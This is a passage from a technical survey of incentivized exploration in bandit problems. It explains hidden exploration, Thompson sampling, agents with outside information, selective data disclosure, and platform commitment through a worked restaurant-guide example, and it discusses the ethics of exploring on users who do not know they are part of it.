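Let G be arm 2's expected lead over arm 1, given the principal's data. Let V be E[G·1(G > 0)], the average of G with negative values counted as zero. V is how much an agent would gain on average by seeing the data and switching from arm 1 to arm 2 whenever arm 2 looked better. Agents follow the recommendations if ε is below V/3.

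1. As with a single agent, it is enough to check that agents follow a recommendation for arm 2.
2. The coin and the algorithm's own random choices carry no information about the arms beyond the data. An agent can therefore value a recommendation for arm 2 by averaging G over all the cases that produce it. (The agent must have no other source of information. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, show that obedience can fail if agents hold private information.)
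3. With probability 1 − ε the round is for exploitation, and the principal recommends arm 2 exactly when G is positive. These cases contribute (1 − ε)V.
4. With probability ε the round is for exploration. At worst, the algorithm recommends arm 2 only when G is negative. If Δ is arm 1's lead in prior mean, G averages −Δ overall, so its negative part averages −(V + Δ). These cases contribute at least −ε(V + Δ).
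5. The sum is positive if V > ε(2V + Δ). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither V nor Δ can exceed 1 and the bracket is at most 3. Hence ε < V/3 is enough.

In the original town with fixed rewards, G is +0.3 with probability 0.4 and −0.3 with probability 0.6 once the first diner has eaten at the old restaurant. V is 0.12, the same value the first diner's report would have had for the second. The rule allows ε up to 0.04, or one exploring diner in 25.

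The guide could explore far more often than that. Most of the slack comes from step 5, where the rule replaces the bracket's true value, 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, with 3. Using the true value raises the limit to 0.4. The rest comes from step 4, which allows for an algorithm that recommends the new restaurant only where the old one is good. An algorithm that always chooses the new restaurant also recommends it where the old one is bad, so the diner keeps the whole gain of 0.12 instead of a share 1 − ε of it. The loss is 0.18ε, which equals the gain at ε = 2/3, the same limit as when the guide was persuading only the second diner.

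With noisy meals, the limits depend on how many diners the guide first sends to the old restaurant.

| Meals at the old restaurant (N₀) | V | Limit on ε by the V/3 rule | True limit, any algorithm | True limit, always the new restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.030 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

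The original version by Mansour and colleagues avoids the slack when the aim is only to collect samples of arm 2. It divides agents into groups of L and picks one agent at random from each group to try arm 2, while the others get the arm that looks best. Agents follow their recommendations if L is at least 1 + Δ/V. After ten meals at the old restaurant, this minimum is 1.52, so groups of two are large enough. Once 30 diners have eaten, the new restaurant has had at least ten visits.

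The guide doesn't need to lower ε over time, because V never falls. G is a martingale, so its average over the cases in which today's data favour arm 2 will be the same tomorrow, although G may change in individual cases. Switching to arm 2 in exactly these cases would therefore still be worth V tomorrow, and switching whenever tomorrow's data favour arm 2 is worth at least as much. This argument fails if the guide publishes its results, because later diners would then know as much as the guide and it would have to build up its advantage again.

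### What the guide still learns

Given the same data, an exploitation round yields at least as much on average as an exploration round. The whole procedure therefore does at least as well per round as the bandit algorithm would if it took one step every 1/ε rounds. Slivkins turns this into a bound on regret, averaged over the prior:

regret over T rounds ≤ N₀ + (1/ε) × (the algorithm's regret over its own εT rounds).

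If the algorithm's own regret grows as √T over T rounds, the total regret grows as √(T/ε). Ignoring constants, a million diners would lose about 1,000 in total if the algorithm ran by itself, 1,600 with ε = 0.4 and 5,000 with ε = 0.04. The careless rounding in step 5 therefore makes the guaranteed regret about three times as large.

Kremer and colleagues also had a preliminary method for noisy rewards, whose regret bound grows as T^(2/3) in the number of rounds T, or about 10,000 over a million rounds. The method fixes its exploration schedule in advance, while a good bandit algorithm stops trying an arm once there is enough evidence that it is worse.

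Calculating posterior means requires the exact prior, which a real platform seldom has. Mansour and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that compares average results and eliminates arms until one is left. The principal needs to know only the order of the prior means, the lowest prior mean to within a factor of two, and a large enough number of initial samples. Agents may even have different priors, as long as they agree on the order and the principal's values are valid for each agent's prior. The method of Ramalingam and colleagues doesn't use the prior, but it works only when agents are unsure of their place in line.

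Because the exploration rounds can run any algorithm, the principal can use them for purposes other than finding the best arm. For example, a regulator might want to identify the worst products so it can ban them, and diners would never study bad restaurants in detail on their own. The method also works if agents have visible traits that affect their rewards, or if a review contains more than one rating.

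Mansour and colleagues suggest medical trials as an application, though they call their model highly idealized. Paying people to take part may attract mostly poorer patients, which could bias the findings. By contrast, a patient who follows a recommendation expects to do at least as well as with the treatment that looked best beforehand. The method requires the organizers to know more than the patients. As far as Mansour and colleagues know, informed consent rules allow this, because they don't require a trial to reveal its results while it is still running.

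### Which arms can be explored

Hidden exploration requires V to be positive, meaning that after some number of results from arm 1, arm 2 must have a chance of looking better. Slivkins proves that no recommendation rule can work without this condition if indifferent agents choose arm 1.

The first agent chooses arm 1. Suppose nobody has tried arm 2 before some later round. The principal then has results only from arm 1, and whatever they are, arm 2 looks no better than arm 1. The principal may give the same recommendation after different sets of results. Arm 2's expected advantage isn't positive after any of them, so its average isn't positive either, and the next agent doesn't try arm 2. The same argument applies to every later agent, so nobody ever tries arm 2.

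If the arms are independent, the condition is that arm 1 might be worth less than arm 2's prior mean. Correlated arms can fail it in a less obvious way. Suppose the new restaurant's average is either 0.3 below the old one's or 0.2 above it, with equal odds, however good the old one is. Then no number of meals at the old one reveals anything about the difference, so a guide can never persuade anyone to try the new one without paying them, though a payment of 0.05, the expected loss from switching, is enough.

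*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that with more than two independent arms, the condition applies to pairs of arms. Except under some degenerate priors, a principal can get agents to explore a given arm if and only if each other arm has some chance of being worth less than the given arm's prior mean. Because the arms are independent, there is then also some chance that all the others are worth less than that at once.

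The condition can hold by a very small margin. Suppose people's belief about the old restaurant is as firm as if they had read about a hundred reviews, four-fifths of them good. Its posterior mean can fall below 0.5 only after at least 61 more meals, nearly all of them bad. The probability that the restaurant satisfies fewer than half its diners is about two in ten billion. Hidden exploration would then send fewer than one diner in a billion to explore.

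### Thompson sampling

Sellke and Slivkins study the *price of incentives*, the performance a principal loses because agents must be willing to follow its recommendations. Hidden exploration multiplies the regret, because the bandit algorithm always runs at a fraction ε of its full speed, and for some priors ε is tiny. They show that the principal can instead limit the loss to a fixed amount at the start.

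Their method uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible value for each arm from the posterior and recommends the arm with the highest draw. It therefore recommends each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best, given the data so far. With K arms, its regret over T rounds is at most about √(KT), and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

Agents don't always follow Thompson sampling's recommendations from the beginning. In the original town, suppose the first diner has eaten at the old restaurant. Whether that meal was worth 0.8 or 0.2, the new restaurant is better only if it is worth 1, which has probability 1/2, so Thompson sampling recommends it half the time. The second diner therefore learns nothing from the recommendation. She still expects 0.56 from the old restaurant and 0.5 from the new one, so she chooses the old one whatever is recommended.

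Once the principal has enough results from every arm, agents follow Thompson sampling without any changes to it. Consider an agent who gets a recommendation for arm i and wonders about arm j. Thompson sampling recommends i with the probability that i is best. The agent's average gain from following therefore has the same sign as the average *estimated* lead of i over j in the cases where i really is best. The *true* lead is never negative in those cases. With N results per arm, the estimates are off by roughly 1/√N, so for large enough N the errors are too small to cancel the true lead. The number required is

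N = C × log(1/δ) / g²,

where g is the smallest average lead of any arm over any other (counting negative leads as zero), δ is the smallest prior probability that an arm is the best one, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. After that, agents remain willing to follow, because new results raise their average gain from doing so or leave it unchanged. If all arms have the same prior mean, agents follow from the first round.

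The principal must fix the date of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal the results. For example, suppose the collection stage usually lasts longer when arm 2 is good. An agent who gets a recommendation for arm 2 at a time when only Thompson sampling could have produced it would conclude that the collection stage ended early and that arm 2 is probably bad.

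The extra regret is at most the number of rounds the principal needs to collect the initial samples. It may be less, since agents also get decent rewards during that stage, but Sellke and Slivkins leave open how much less. They point out that the principal could buy the samples. If the arms are restaurants that want a place on a platform, each could pay an entry fee to subsidize its first visits. With yes-or-no rewards and moderately firm beliefs, the number of samples needed per restaurant grows only as the logarithm of the number of restaurants.

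### Why exploration compounds

A principal without money has to collect the initial samples by persuasion. Hidden exploration with a fixed ε is inefficient because each trial makes the next one easier to justify, so the principal could raise ε over time.

Suppose the old restaurant in the town with fixed rewards is instead worth 0.8 with probability 0.999 and 0.2 otherwise. The second diner will accept a recommendation policy that sends them to the new restaurant in about one in a thousand of the towns where the old one is worth 0.8. With ε fixed at that level, the first trial comes after about a thousand diners on average.

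The guide can also use what it learns. In a town where somebody has already tried the new restaurant, the guide knows with probability one half that it is worth 1, and the next diner then gains 0.2 by following the advice, so the expected gain is 0.1 per explored town. The first diner to try the new restaurant in an unexplored town loses an expected 0.3. The gains in three explored towns therefore offset the loss from exploring a fourth, and the number of explored towns grows by a third with each diner. When the few towns where the old restaurant is bad are also counted, the twenty-first diner completes the exploration everywhere. If the chance of a bad old restaurant were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, this would take only 24 more diners.

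The algorithm by Sellke and Slivkins does the same with noisy rewards and many arms. It explores one arm at a time, from the highest prior mean to the lowest, in phases of N rounds.

1. It starts from an unlikely event in which all the earlier arms gave nothing but zeros in their first few samples. The next arm then looks best, so agents are willing to try it.
2. If an exploration phase has already taken place, the principal has N results for the new arm. It uses them to recommend the arm in such a way that agents gain a margin of at least λ on average compared with choosing any earlier arm.
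3. If no exploration phase has taken place, the principal starts one with a small probability and otherwise exploits. It sets this probability so that the losses from new exploration are no larger than the margin from step 2. The overall probability that the arm has been through an exploration phase then grows by a factor of 1 + λ.
4. It repeats the last two steps until that probability reaches 1, then moves on to the next arm.

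An agent can't tell whether a recommendation comes from step 2 or step 3. If p is the probability of the unlikely event at the start, the number of rounds is proportional to at most

K × N × (1/λ) × log(1/(λp)).

The tiny p matters only through its logarithm, just as a thousandfold smaller doubt about the old restaurant cost only 24 extra diners.

### Many arms and firm beliefs

Mansour and colleagues found that the number of rounds their method needs could grow exponentially with the number of arms, and conjectured that this was unavoidable, but it can be avoided for most priors. If every arm has some chance of being better than the highest prior mean, λ has a lower limit that doesn't depend on K, and the formula grows as K³. One factor of K comes from exploring the arms in turn, another from the samples that Thompson sampling may need from each, and the third from the logarithm, because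 p shrinks exponentially with the number of arms that must return only zeros. Sellke and Slivkins also give a faster algorithm for these priors, in which the number of rounds grows in proportion to K if the number of samples per arm is fixed.

The conjecture does hold for some priors. Suppose many restaurants are each equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3, and one more is never worth more than 0.5. Diners can always pick one of the others at random and expect the average value of those restaurants. The last restaurant can beat that average only if fewer than a third of the others are worth 0.9. The probability of that falls exponentially as the number of others grows, so the number of rounds rises exponentially.

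Firm beliefs are a more common obstacle. Sellke and Slivkins give a short proof that no method can avoid the resulting delay. Suppose a principal guarantees that somebody tries arm 2 within T rounds. Every agent who tries it must expect it to be at least as good as arm 1, so the total expected lead over all these trials can't be negative. At best for the principal, agents choose arm 2 only once when it is worse and in all T rounds when it is better. So T must be at least

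(average shortfall of arm 2 when it is worse) / (average lead of arm 2 when it is better),

where both averages count all other cases as zero.

The table applies this formula to two arms with prior means of 0.6 and 0.4 and normally distributed beliefs. The middle column shows about how many yes-or-no reviews would make beliefs this firm.

| Standard deviation of the belief about each arm | Equivalent number of reviews per arm | Minimum number of rounds |
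|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 96 | 4,100 |
| 0.025 | 384 | 4.4 billion |

The standard deviation halves from each row to the next, which takes four times as many reviews. Paying someone to try arm 2 would cost the principal 0.2 in every row. Persuasion depends on people's doubt, so it can do little when they are nearly certain about both arms.

Certainty about only one arm delays exploration much less than certainty about both. With two arms and the usual prior for yes-or-no rewards, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the firmness of the weaker belief, but only as a modest power of the firmness of the stronger one. The old restaurant that was almost certainly worth 0.8 delayed exploration only to the twenty-first diner because the new restaurant still had an even chance of being worth 1. If people hold firm beliefs about two arms with clearly different means, the number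 of rounds again grows exponentially with that firmness.

### Larger problems

These results concern agents who arrive one at a time and choose from a short list of independent arms. When several drivers use a navigation app at once, each driver's best route depends on where the app sends the others. Mansour and colleagues describe a follow-up, written with Steven Wu, in which the principal coordinates its recommendations so that each agent does best to follow if the others do. Some combinations of choices may be impossible to explore this way, so the method aims to explore every combination that agents can be persuaded to try.

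In *reinforcement learning*, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next, so the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the series. Slivkins notes that hidden exploration doesn't scale to problems of this size and that Simchowitz and Slivkins used a different technique for them in 2024.

In *combinatorial* problems, each choice is a set of components with separate results, such as a route made up of road segments. Hu and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the components' values are independent, agents follow Thompson sampling after enough samples of each component, but their methods for collecting those samples could take exponentially many rounds. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* uses the compounding method to collect them. The number of rounds then grows as a power of the number of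 components, divided by a measure of how easily the principal can convince agents to choose a set containing a given component. For some priors that measure is very small, so the number of rounds can still be large.

In *linear* problems, each arm has d numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights are unknown and the same for all arms, so a single result gives information about many arms. The arms are therefore no longer independent, and the earlier proof for Thompson sampling fails. The same paper replaces independence with geometric conditions. The possible weights must be spread evenly over a convex region that is not too thin in any direction, and the arms must be at least a distance s apart. Agents then follow Thompson sampling after roughly d⁴/s² samples, provided the samples cover all directions well.

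Correlation between arms also causes problems that don't arise when arms are independent. In an example with two features and three arms, agents follow Thompson sampling in the first round but not in the second, so more data can make them less willing to follow it. In another example, any method of persuasion needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d just to collect the initial samples.

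Schiffer and Sellke (2025) show in *Geometry Meets Incentives* that exploration no longer takes exponentially many samples if the available arms form a ball, meaning that every mixture of features up to a certain size is available. They attribute the difference to the shape of the set. In the exponential example, the arms form a solid with flat sides and corners, and the arm that looks best at the start is at a corner. A little information doesn't move the best choice away from that corner, so the principal can't use it to get a little exploration.

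When the arms form a ball, any news shifts the best choice slightly. The principal can make this shift point in a direction that nobody has explored, and the results from the new arm allow the next recommendation to go at least twice as far that way. After enough doublings, the principal has explored the direction properly and starts on another. The number of rounds grows only as a power of the dimension d.

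This method requires that the unknown weights vary in every direction and do not all lie on one side of any flat boundary through zero. Combining it with Thompson sampling slightly weakens the guarantee, because an agent might then gain a tiny amount by disobeying. Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes, but a platform with a fixed list of products is closer to the solid with corners.

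## When agents know more than the principal thinks, or do not obey

The persuasion results so far rest on five premises. The principal commits in advance to a rule that the agents know. The principal and the agents share a prior. Agents learn about earlier results only from the principal. An indifferent agent takes the action the theory requires. Agents interpret messages using Bayes' rule. None of these premises holds exactly for a real restaurant guide, so it matters how much exploration survives when one of them fails.

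### Diners who hear from friends

The assumption about outside information is the easiest to doubt, because diners talk to each other. Suppose that in the original town, where one meal reveals a restaurant's value, each diner has an even chance of hearing from friends about all earlier meals, and the guide can't tell who has heard. The guide follows the same rule as before, recommending the new restaurant to the second diner whenever the old one is bad, and two times in three when the old one is good.

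In the 40 towns out of 100 where the old restaurant is bad, the second diner goes to the new one, whether informed or not. In another 40, the old restaurant is good and the guide recommends the new one anyway. Half of these diners have heard from friends that the old one is good, and go there. The other half follow the advice, because they can't infer anything about the old restaurant from having no news. The number of trials of the new restaurant falls from 80 to 60.

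The guide can keep trying, though. Suppose it recommends the new restaurant to the third diner wherever that restaurant is untried or has proved to be worth 1. Over 100 towns, an uninformed third diner gains 18 and loses 12 by following, so uninformed diners follow and try the restaurant in half of the remaining 40 towns that evening. Diners try it in half of the rest the next evening, and so on. Without the gossip, the third diner would have tried it in all 40.

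### Advice that only some agents follow

Chakarov and colleagues analyse this problem with a different pair of arms. Arm 1 is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Arm 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each agent privately sees the whole history with probability 1/2. The first agent takes arm 1, which has a mean of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for arm 2.

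If the principal knew which agents were informed, it could avoid any difficulty by recommending to each of them whatever that agent would choose anyway, ignoring the round, and running its usual scheme on the others.

When the principal doesn't know which agents are informed, incentive compatibility becomes too strict, because each recommendation has to be best for informed and uninformed agents alike. Suppose arm 1 turns out to be worth 0.7. An informed agent won't give that up for an arm with a mean of 0.4, so the only incentive-compatible recommendation is arm 1, for every agent in every round. The same is true for any value above 0.4. With probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, arm 1 is worth more than 0.4 and arm 2 is worth 1, and each agent then loses 0.3 on average. Expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.072 per round.

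Chakarov and colleagues solve this by letting some agents refuse. They start from a scheme that works when nobody has outside information.

1. Agent 1 takes arm 1.
2. Agent 2 gets a recommendation for arm 2 if arm 1 is worth less than 0.799. Arm 1 then averages 0.3995, just below arm 2's 0.4.
3. Agent 3 gets a recommendation for arm 2 if agent 2 found it to be worth 1, or if nobody has tried it. Averaged over these cases, arm 2 is better by 0.18.
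4. Every later agent gets a recommendation for the better arm.

When some agents have outside information, the principal repeats a step whenever an agent refuses. Informed agents won't explore at a loss, but uninformed ones will, and the principal needs two attempts on average to reach an uninformed agent. Once one explores, the principal knows both arms and the losses stop. The principal still recommends arm 2, but no longer requires that everyone who might receive the recommendation want to follow it.

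The proof has a gap, because it treats a repeated recommendation as a new one. Agent 3 may get a recommendation for arm 2 because agent 2 refused it, and agent 2 refuses only when arm 1 is worth more than 0.4, which makes arm 2 less likely to be the better arm. The scheme still works, because arm 2 is better by 0.03 on average across all the cases where agent 3 gets this recommendation, and the margin widens for later agents.

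If every agent sees the history, no message helps. Whenever arm 1 is worth more than 0.4, all agents know it and choose it, and the principal would have to pay someone to try arm 2.

### Neighbours and predecessors

A scheme can fail if an agent sees even one other person's choice. In the two-restaurant town, the guide sends the second diner to the old restaurant only if it is worth 0.8. A third diner who saw the second go there would know that the old restaurant is good and that nobody has tried the new one, so they would refuse to explore.

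*Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies agents who see the choices of their neighbours in a social network, but not the rewards. If at most N^β of the N agents have more than N^α neighbours, and 2α + β is less than 1, the principal can still come close to the best possible result in a large population. With a million agents, α = β = 0.3 satisfies the condition and allows up to 63 agents to have more than 63 neighbours each. These numbers only give a sense of scale, because the result is for very large N.

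*Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* lets each agent also see the previous agent's reward. In its example, an innkeeper with a shellfish allergy wants to find out whether a new seafood restaurant is better than a familiar one. The inn has one room, and each arriving guest hears from the previous guest where they ate and whether they enjoyed it. The new restaurant looks better at first, so guests try it unprompted. But if a guest goes back to the familiar restaurant, the next guest assumes there was a good reason and does the same, as do all later guests.

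The innkeeper can't avoid this by advising only every other guest, because the choices of the guests in between reveal something about earlier guests' experiences. A third guest who sees the second at the familiar restaurant can infer that the first either ate there too or had a bad meal at the new one.

The solution begins with a long period in which the innkeeper gives no advice. If every guest in that period tried the new restaurant and most of them liked it, the innkeeper knows it is better but announces this only some of the time. Otherwise, the innkeeper announces a trial period. A guest who hears this announcement can't rule out that the new restaurant has already done well, and the innkeeper chooses how often to make each announcement so that the guest is indifferent. During the trial period, the innkeeper sends the next guest to the new restaurant after every visit to the familiar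 one, and to the familiar one after every bad meal at the new one. This continues until the new restaurant has had enough visits. The trial period needs a time limit, which slightly upsets the guests' indifference, and tiny payments restore it.

Outside knowledge can hinder learning even without a principal. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies agents who see signals of their predecessors' outcomes but not their predecessors' choices. Learning succeeds when agents' private information is very noisy and fails when it is very accurate, because accurate information makes predecessors' choices harder to predict and their outcomes harder to interpret.

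### Any reasonable choice

Outside information also weakens the premise that agents use Bayes' rule. What earlier agents did may depend on things they heard or on how they broke ties, and a later agent may have no probabilities for either. So Chakarov and colleagues assume only that agents avoid *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if another one is at least as good in every scenario the agent considers possible and strictly better in at least one. The principal therefore has to plan for the worst combination of undominated actions.

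A well-chosen message can leave an agent only one reasonable action. Suppose arm 1 is worth exactly 1/2 and arm 2 is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. The first agent may pick either. If the first agent picks arm 2, the principal tells the second agent its value. If the first agent picks arm 1, the principal sends a random number between 1/2 and 1. If the second agent reads 0.7, either arm 2 is worth 0.7, or nobody has tried it and it is worth 1/2 on average, the same as arm 1. On average, then, arm 2 is at least as good as arm 1 and may be better, so the agent takes it. A number below 1/2 must be arm 2's actual value, so the agent takes arm 1. After two rounds, the principal knows both values.

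Chakarov and colleagues compare three assumptions about agents. The strictest is that an agent follows advice only if the recommended action is the only undominated one. The most convenient for the principal is that an agent follows any advice that is undominated. Loosely between these is the assumption that an agent may take any undominated action. The table shows, for five examples, whether the principal can make the average loss per agent shrink to zero.

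| Example | Follows only advice that is the sole reasonable choice | Follows any reasonable advice | Free to take any reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms that tie at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each agent sees the history half the time | No | No | Yes |
| Every agent sees the history | No | No | No |
| Two possible priors, two arms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two possible priors, three arms | No | Yes | No |

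Each row describes one example, so a "no" means that persuasion can fail in that kind of setting, not that it always does. Without outside information, an agent strictly prefers to follow the advice at each step of the scheme for the uniform arm.

The last two rows concern the shared prior. In the fourth, one arm succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but nobody knows which is which. One trial is enough to show which arm to use from then on. In the fifth, one of the first two arms is worth 0.5 and the other 0, and again nobody knows which. A third arm is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 0.55. A cautious agent who always takes the third arm is never unreasonable, since either of the others might be worth nothing. If all agents do this, the average loss is 0.125 per round, and the principal never learns which of the first two arms is good, though a single obedient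 agent could reveal it by trying either one.

So disagreement about the prior doesn't by itself rule out getting agents to explore. The previous sections also described methods that need agreement only on the order of the prior means, or no agreement if agents are unsure of their place in line.

The assumption about how agents break ties usually matters little, as the case of the indifferent second diner showed. Chakarov and colleagues find that laziness does more harm. Suppose agents don't switch for a gain smaller than some ε, as a driver might keep to a familiar route even if another would save a minute. Arm 1 is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and arm 2 is always within ε/2 of 1/2. If everyone starts on arm 2, they can reasonably stay there forever, whatever the principal tells them, and lose about a quarter per round on average.

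### Showing past results instead of giving advice

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) argue in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* that agents who receive only a recommendation must either trust that following it is in their interest or check this themselves, which requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm and sophisticated reasoning. Some people may also dislike advice that comes without supporting information, or the thought of being singled out to explore.

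Their platform shows each agent the choices and results of some earlier agents, without giving advice. It works under two restrictions. Before anyone arrives, it must decide whose results each agent will see, so it can't pick out results that favour one arm. And an agent who sees somebody's result must also see everything that person saw, so the agent doesn't have to guess why that person chose as they did. With both restrictions in place, agents can take the results at face value.

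The simplest version divides the first arrivals into small *focus groups*. Members see only the results of earlier members of their own group, and everyone who comes after the groups sees all the results. Suppose diners choose the restaurant with the higher average rating, count an untried restaurant as 1/2, and break ties in favor of the old one. The old restaurant serves good meals 80 percent of the time. In a group of two, the first diner goes to the old restaurant, and if the meal is bad, which happens one time in five, the second tries the new one. A thousand groups produce about 200 trials of the new restaurant. If all 2,000 diners had seen one another's results, they might well have settled on the old one after a few good meals.

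The method relies on bad luck, so it wouldn't work in the town with fixed rewards. Immorlica and colleagues guarantee enough bad luck by assuming that every arm succeeds between one-third and two-thirds of the time. They also make three assumptions about behaviour.

- An agent with no results for an arm estimates its success rate as at least 1/3.
- Once an agent has seen at least M results for an arm, the estimate is within 1/(16√n) of the arm's average, where n is the number of results.
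- With between 1 and M − 1 results, the estimate can be anything.

Agents may be optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others, and the platform doesn't need to know each agent's biases. Experiments have found that people form beliefs by simple averaging in some social settings. But the second assumption allows little bias. After 100 reviews, an agent's estimate has to be within 0.006 of the average, while chance typically moves an average of 100 yes-or-no reviews by about 0.05.

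The number M measures how firm initial beliefs are. With two arms, each group needs M + 1 members, and the proof guarantees a trial of each arm only when every member has a bad result. The probability of that is at least (1/3)^(M+1), a bound that equals 1 in 9 for M = 1, 1 in 243 for M = 4 and about 1 in 177,000 for M = 10. In simulations, Immorlica and colleagues also found that the loss from exploring this way is acceptable for small M but tends to grow quickly as M increases. Hidden exploration has the same weakness when beliefs are firm.

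The two-level design has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, because it fixes the number of focus groups in advance, however obvious the answer turns out to be. With a million diners and M = 1, the formula gives about 24,000 groups of two, or 5 percent of all diners.

Adding a middle level of *group aggregators*, each of whom sees the results of one collection of focus groups, lowers regret to about T^(4/7). If one arm is much better, every collection shows it, and all the aggregators choose that arm. If the arms are close, different arms look better in different collections by chance, so together the aggregators keep trying both. The exploration therefore adapts to the results even though the platform decided in advance who would see whose results.

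Adding more levels lowers regret further, to T^(8/15) with four levels and about √T with on the order of log log T levels. No algorithm can do substantially better than √T, even with full control over the agents. The design reuses results to keep the number of focus groups manageable, so groups share most of their older data but get their newest data from different places. One version shows every agent a substantial share of the full history.

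These rates describe what happens in the limit. With the constants in the proof, the middle level of the three-level design would contain more people than the whole line unless the line had more than 10²⁴ people. The constants are probably far larger than necessary, but only the two-level design is close to something a platform could copy.

Leaks can also do harm. If a few of the first diners are celebrities whose opinions reach everyone, they may settle on the worse restaurant and lead everyone else to it. Late reviews can do harm too, because several diners who can't yet see one another's results may all choose the same restaurant and produce so much evidence for it that nobody in the group tries the other. Talk among friends and family does little damage if it stays local, and the platform can put people who know each other in the same group.

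### Whether the principal keeps its word

Most models assume the principal commits to a rule. In *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024), for instance, agents see the principal's rule and the principal can't depart from it. But users of a real platform see only their own recommendations, so they can't tell whether the platform is recommending new restaurants more often than its rule allows.

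In the two-restaurant town, the guide needs little commitment. A guide with a discount factor above 0.75 would follow its rule for the third diner even without commitment. It is tempted to break the rule only with the second diner, when it must recommend a good old restaurant one time in three.

Even there, the guide doesn't have to be fully reliable. Suppose diners know that it keeps its rule only some of the time and otherwise recommends the new restaurant whatever it has learned. If it keeps the rule at least one time in three, it can still get 80 trials in 100 towns by being more honest when it does. At exactly one in three, keeping the rule has to mean recommending the old restaurant every time the old restaurant is good. With noisy rewards, the temptation to break the rule comes back every round, because a patient platform would usually like to explore more than its agents would accept.

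Selective disclosure makes cheating by the platform easier to detect. The platform can publish the order that determines who sees whose reviews, and an auditor can check whether the platform followed it.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tests in the laboratory whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. The experiment varies how strongly the sender is bound to a rule and whether the sender's messages are verifiable. The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects when messages are verifiable and when they are not, as we can see from the second diner's choice.

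| Trials by the second diner in 100 towns | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The guide can write anything | 0 | 80 |
| The guide can show or withhold the first diner's report, but not alter it | 40 | 80 |

If the guide can write anything, it can convey some information with commitment but none without it. If it can only show or withhold the report, then without commitment it shows every bad report, and diners infer that silence means a good report, so they learn everything. With commitment, the guide can stay silent in a mix of good and bad cases, so diners learn less.

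Participants responded to commitment in the predicted direction in both cases, but not always by the predicted amount. Some senders revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't, as if they didn't realize they could bind themselves. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*. A platform that writes its rule in software can avoid this mistake, but its users may still not understand the rule. In the experiment, senders also only tried to influence a receiver, and nobody explored for the benefit of people who came later.

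### Exploring without knowing it

Under the guide's original rule, 40 of every 100 second diners explore at an expected loss without knowing they are among the 40. The objection is that the guide withholds information from them because it would change their minds.

The usual reply, which Mansour and colleagues apply to medical trials, is that each person gains in expectation, since anyone who knows the rule could ignore the advice. But when the principal explores as much as it can, the second diner is no better off, expecting 0.56 with or without the guide.

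The expectation also depends on the prior being right. Suppose old restaurants of this kind are good 70 percent of the time instead of 60, and neither the guide nor the diners know it. Over 100 towns, diners who follow the advice gain a total of 9 where the old restaurant is bad and lose a total of 14 where it is good, so they would do better to ignore it.

The average covers two groups of diners that the guide can tell apart. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) takes the stricter view that a recommender should never send a user to an option it knows to be worse, in expectation, than what the user would get by acting alone. In the town, this rules out sending the first diner to the new restaurant, and sending anyone there once the old one has proved to be worth 0.8. The outcome is the same as if the guide published everything, with each later diner losing 0.06 on average,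 so in this example the protection removes the whole gain from secrecy.

Outside information makes the burden of exploring unequal, because the people who explore at a loss are those with the fewest connections. When half the diners hear from friends, an informed second diner expects a payoff of 0.68 and an uninformed one expects 0.56. Only uninformed diners ever try the new restaurant when the old one is good.

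The reply is most convincing when the stakes are small, people use the platform often, and they know the rule. It is less convincing for a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment. Users who have never been told that some recommendations are experiments can't have agreed to them, whatever the average outcome.

A platform that pays people to explore can tell them openly what the money is for. Focus groups are a partial answer, because their members see real reviews and choose for themselves. But members are still worse off for the benefit of later diners, because the platform withholds reviews it could have shown them.
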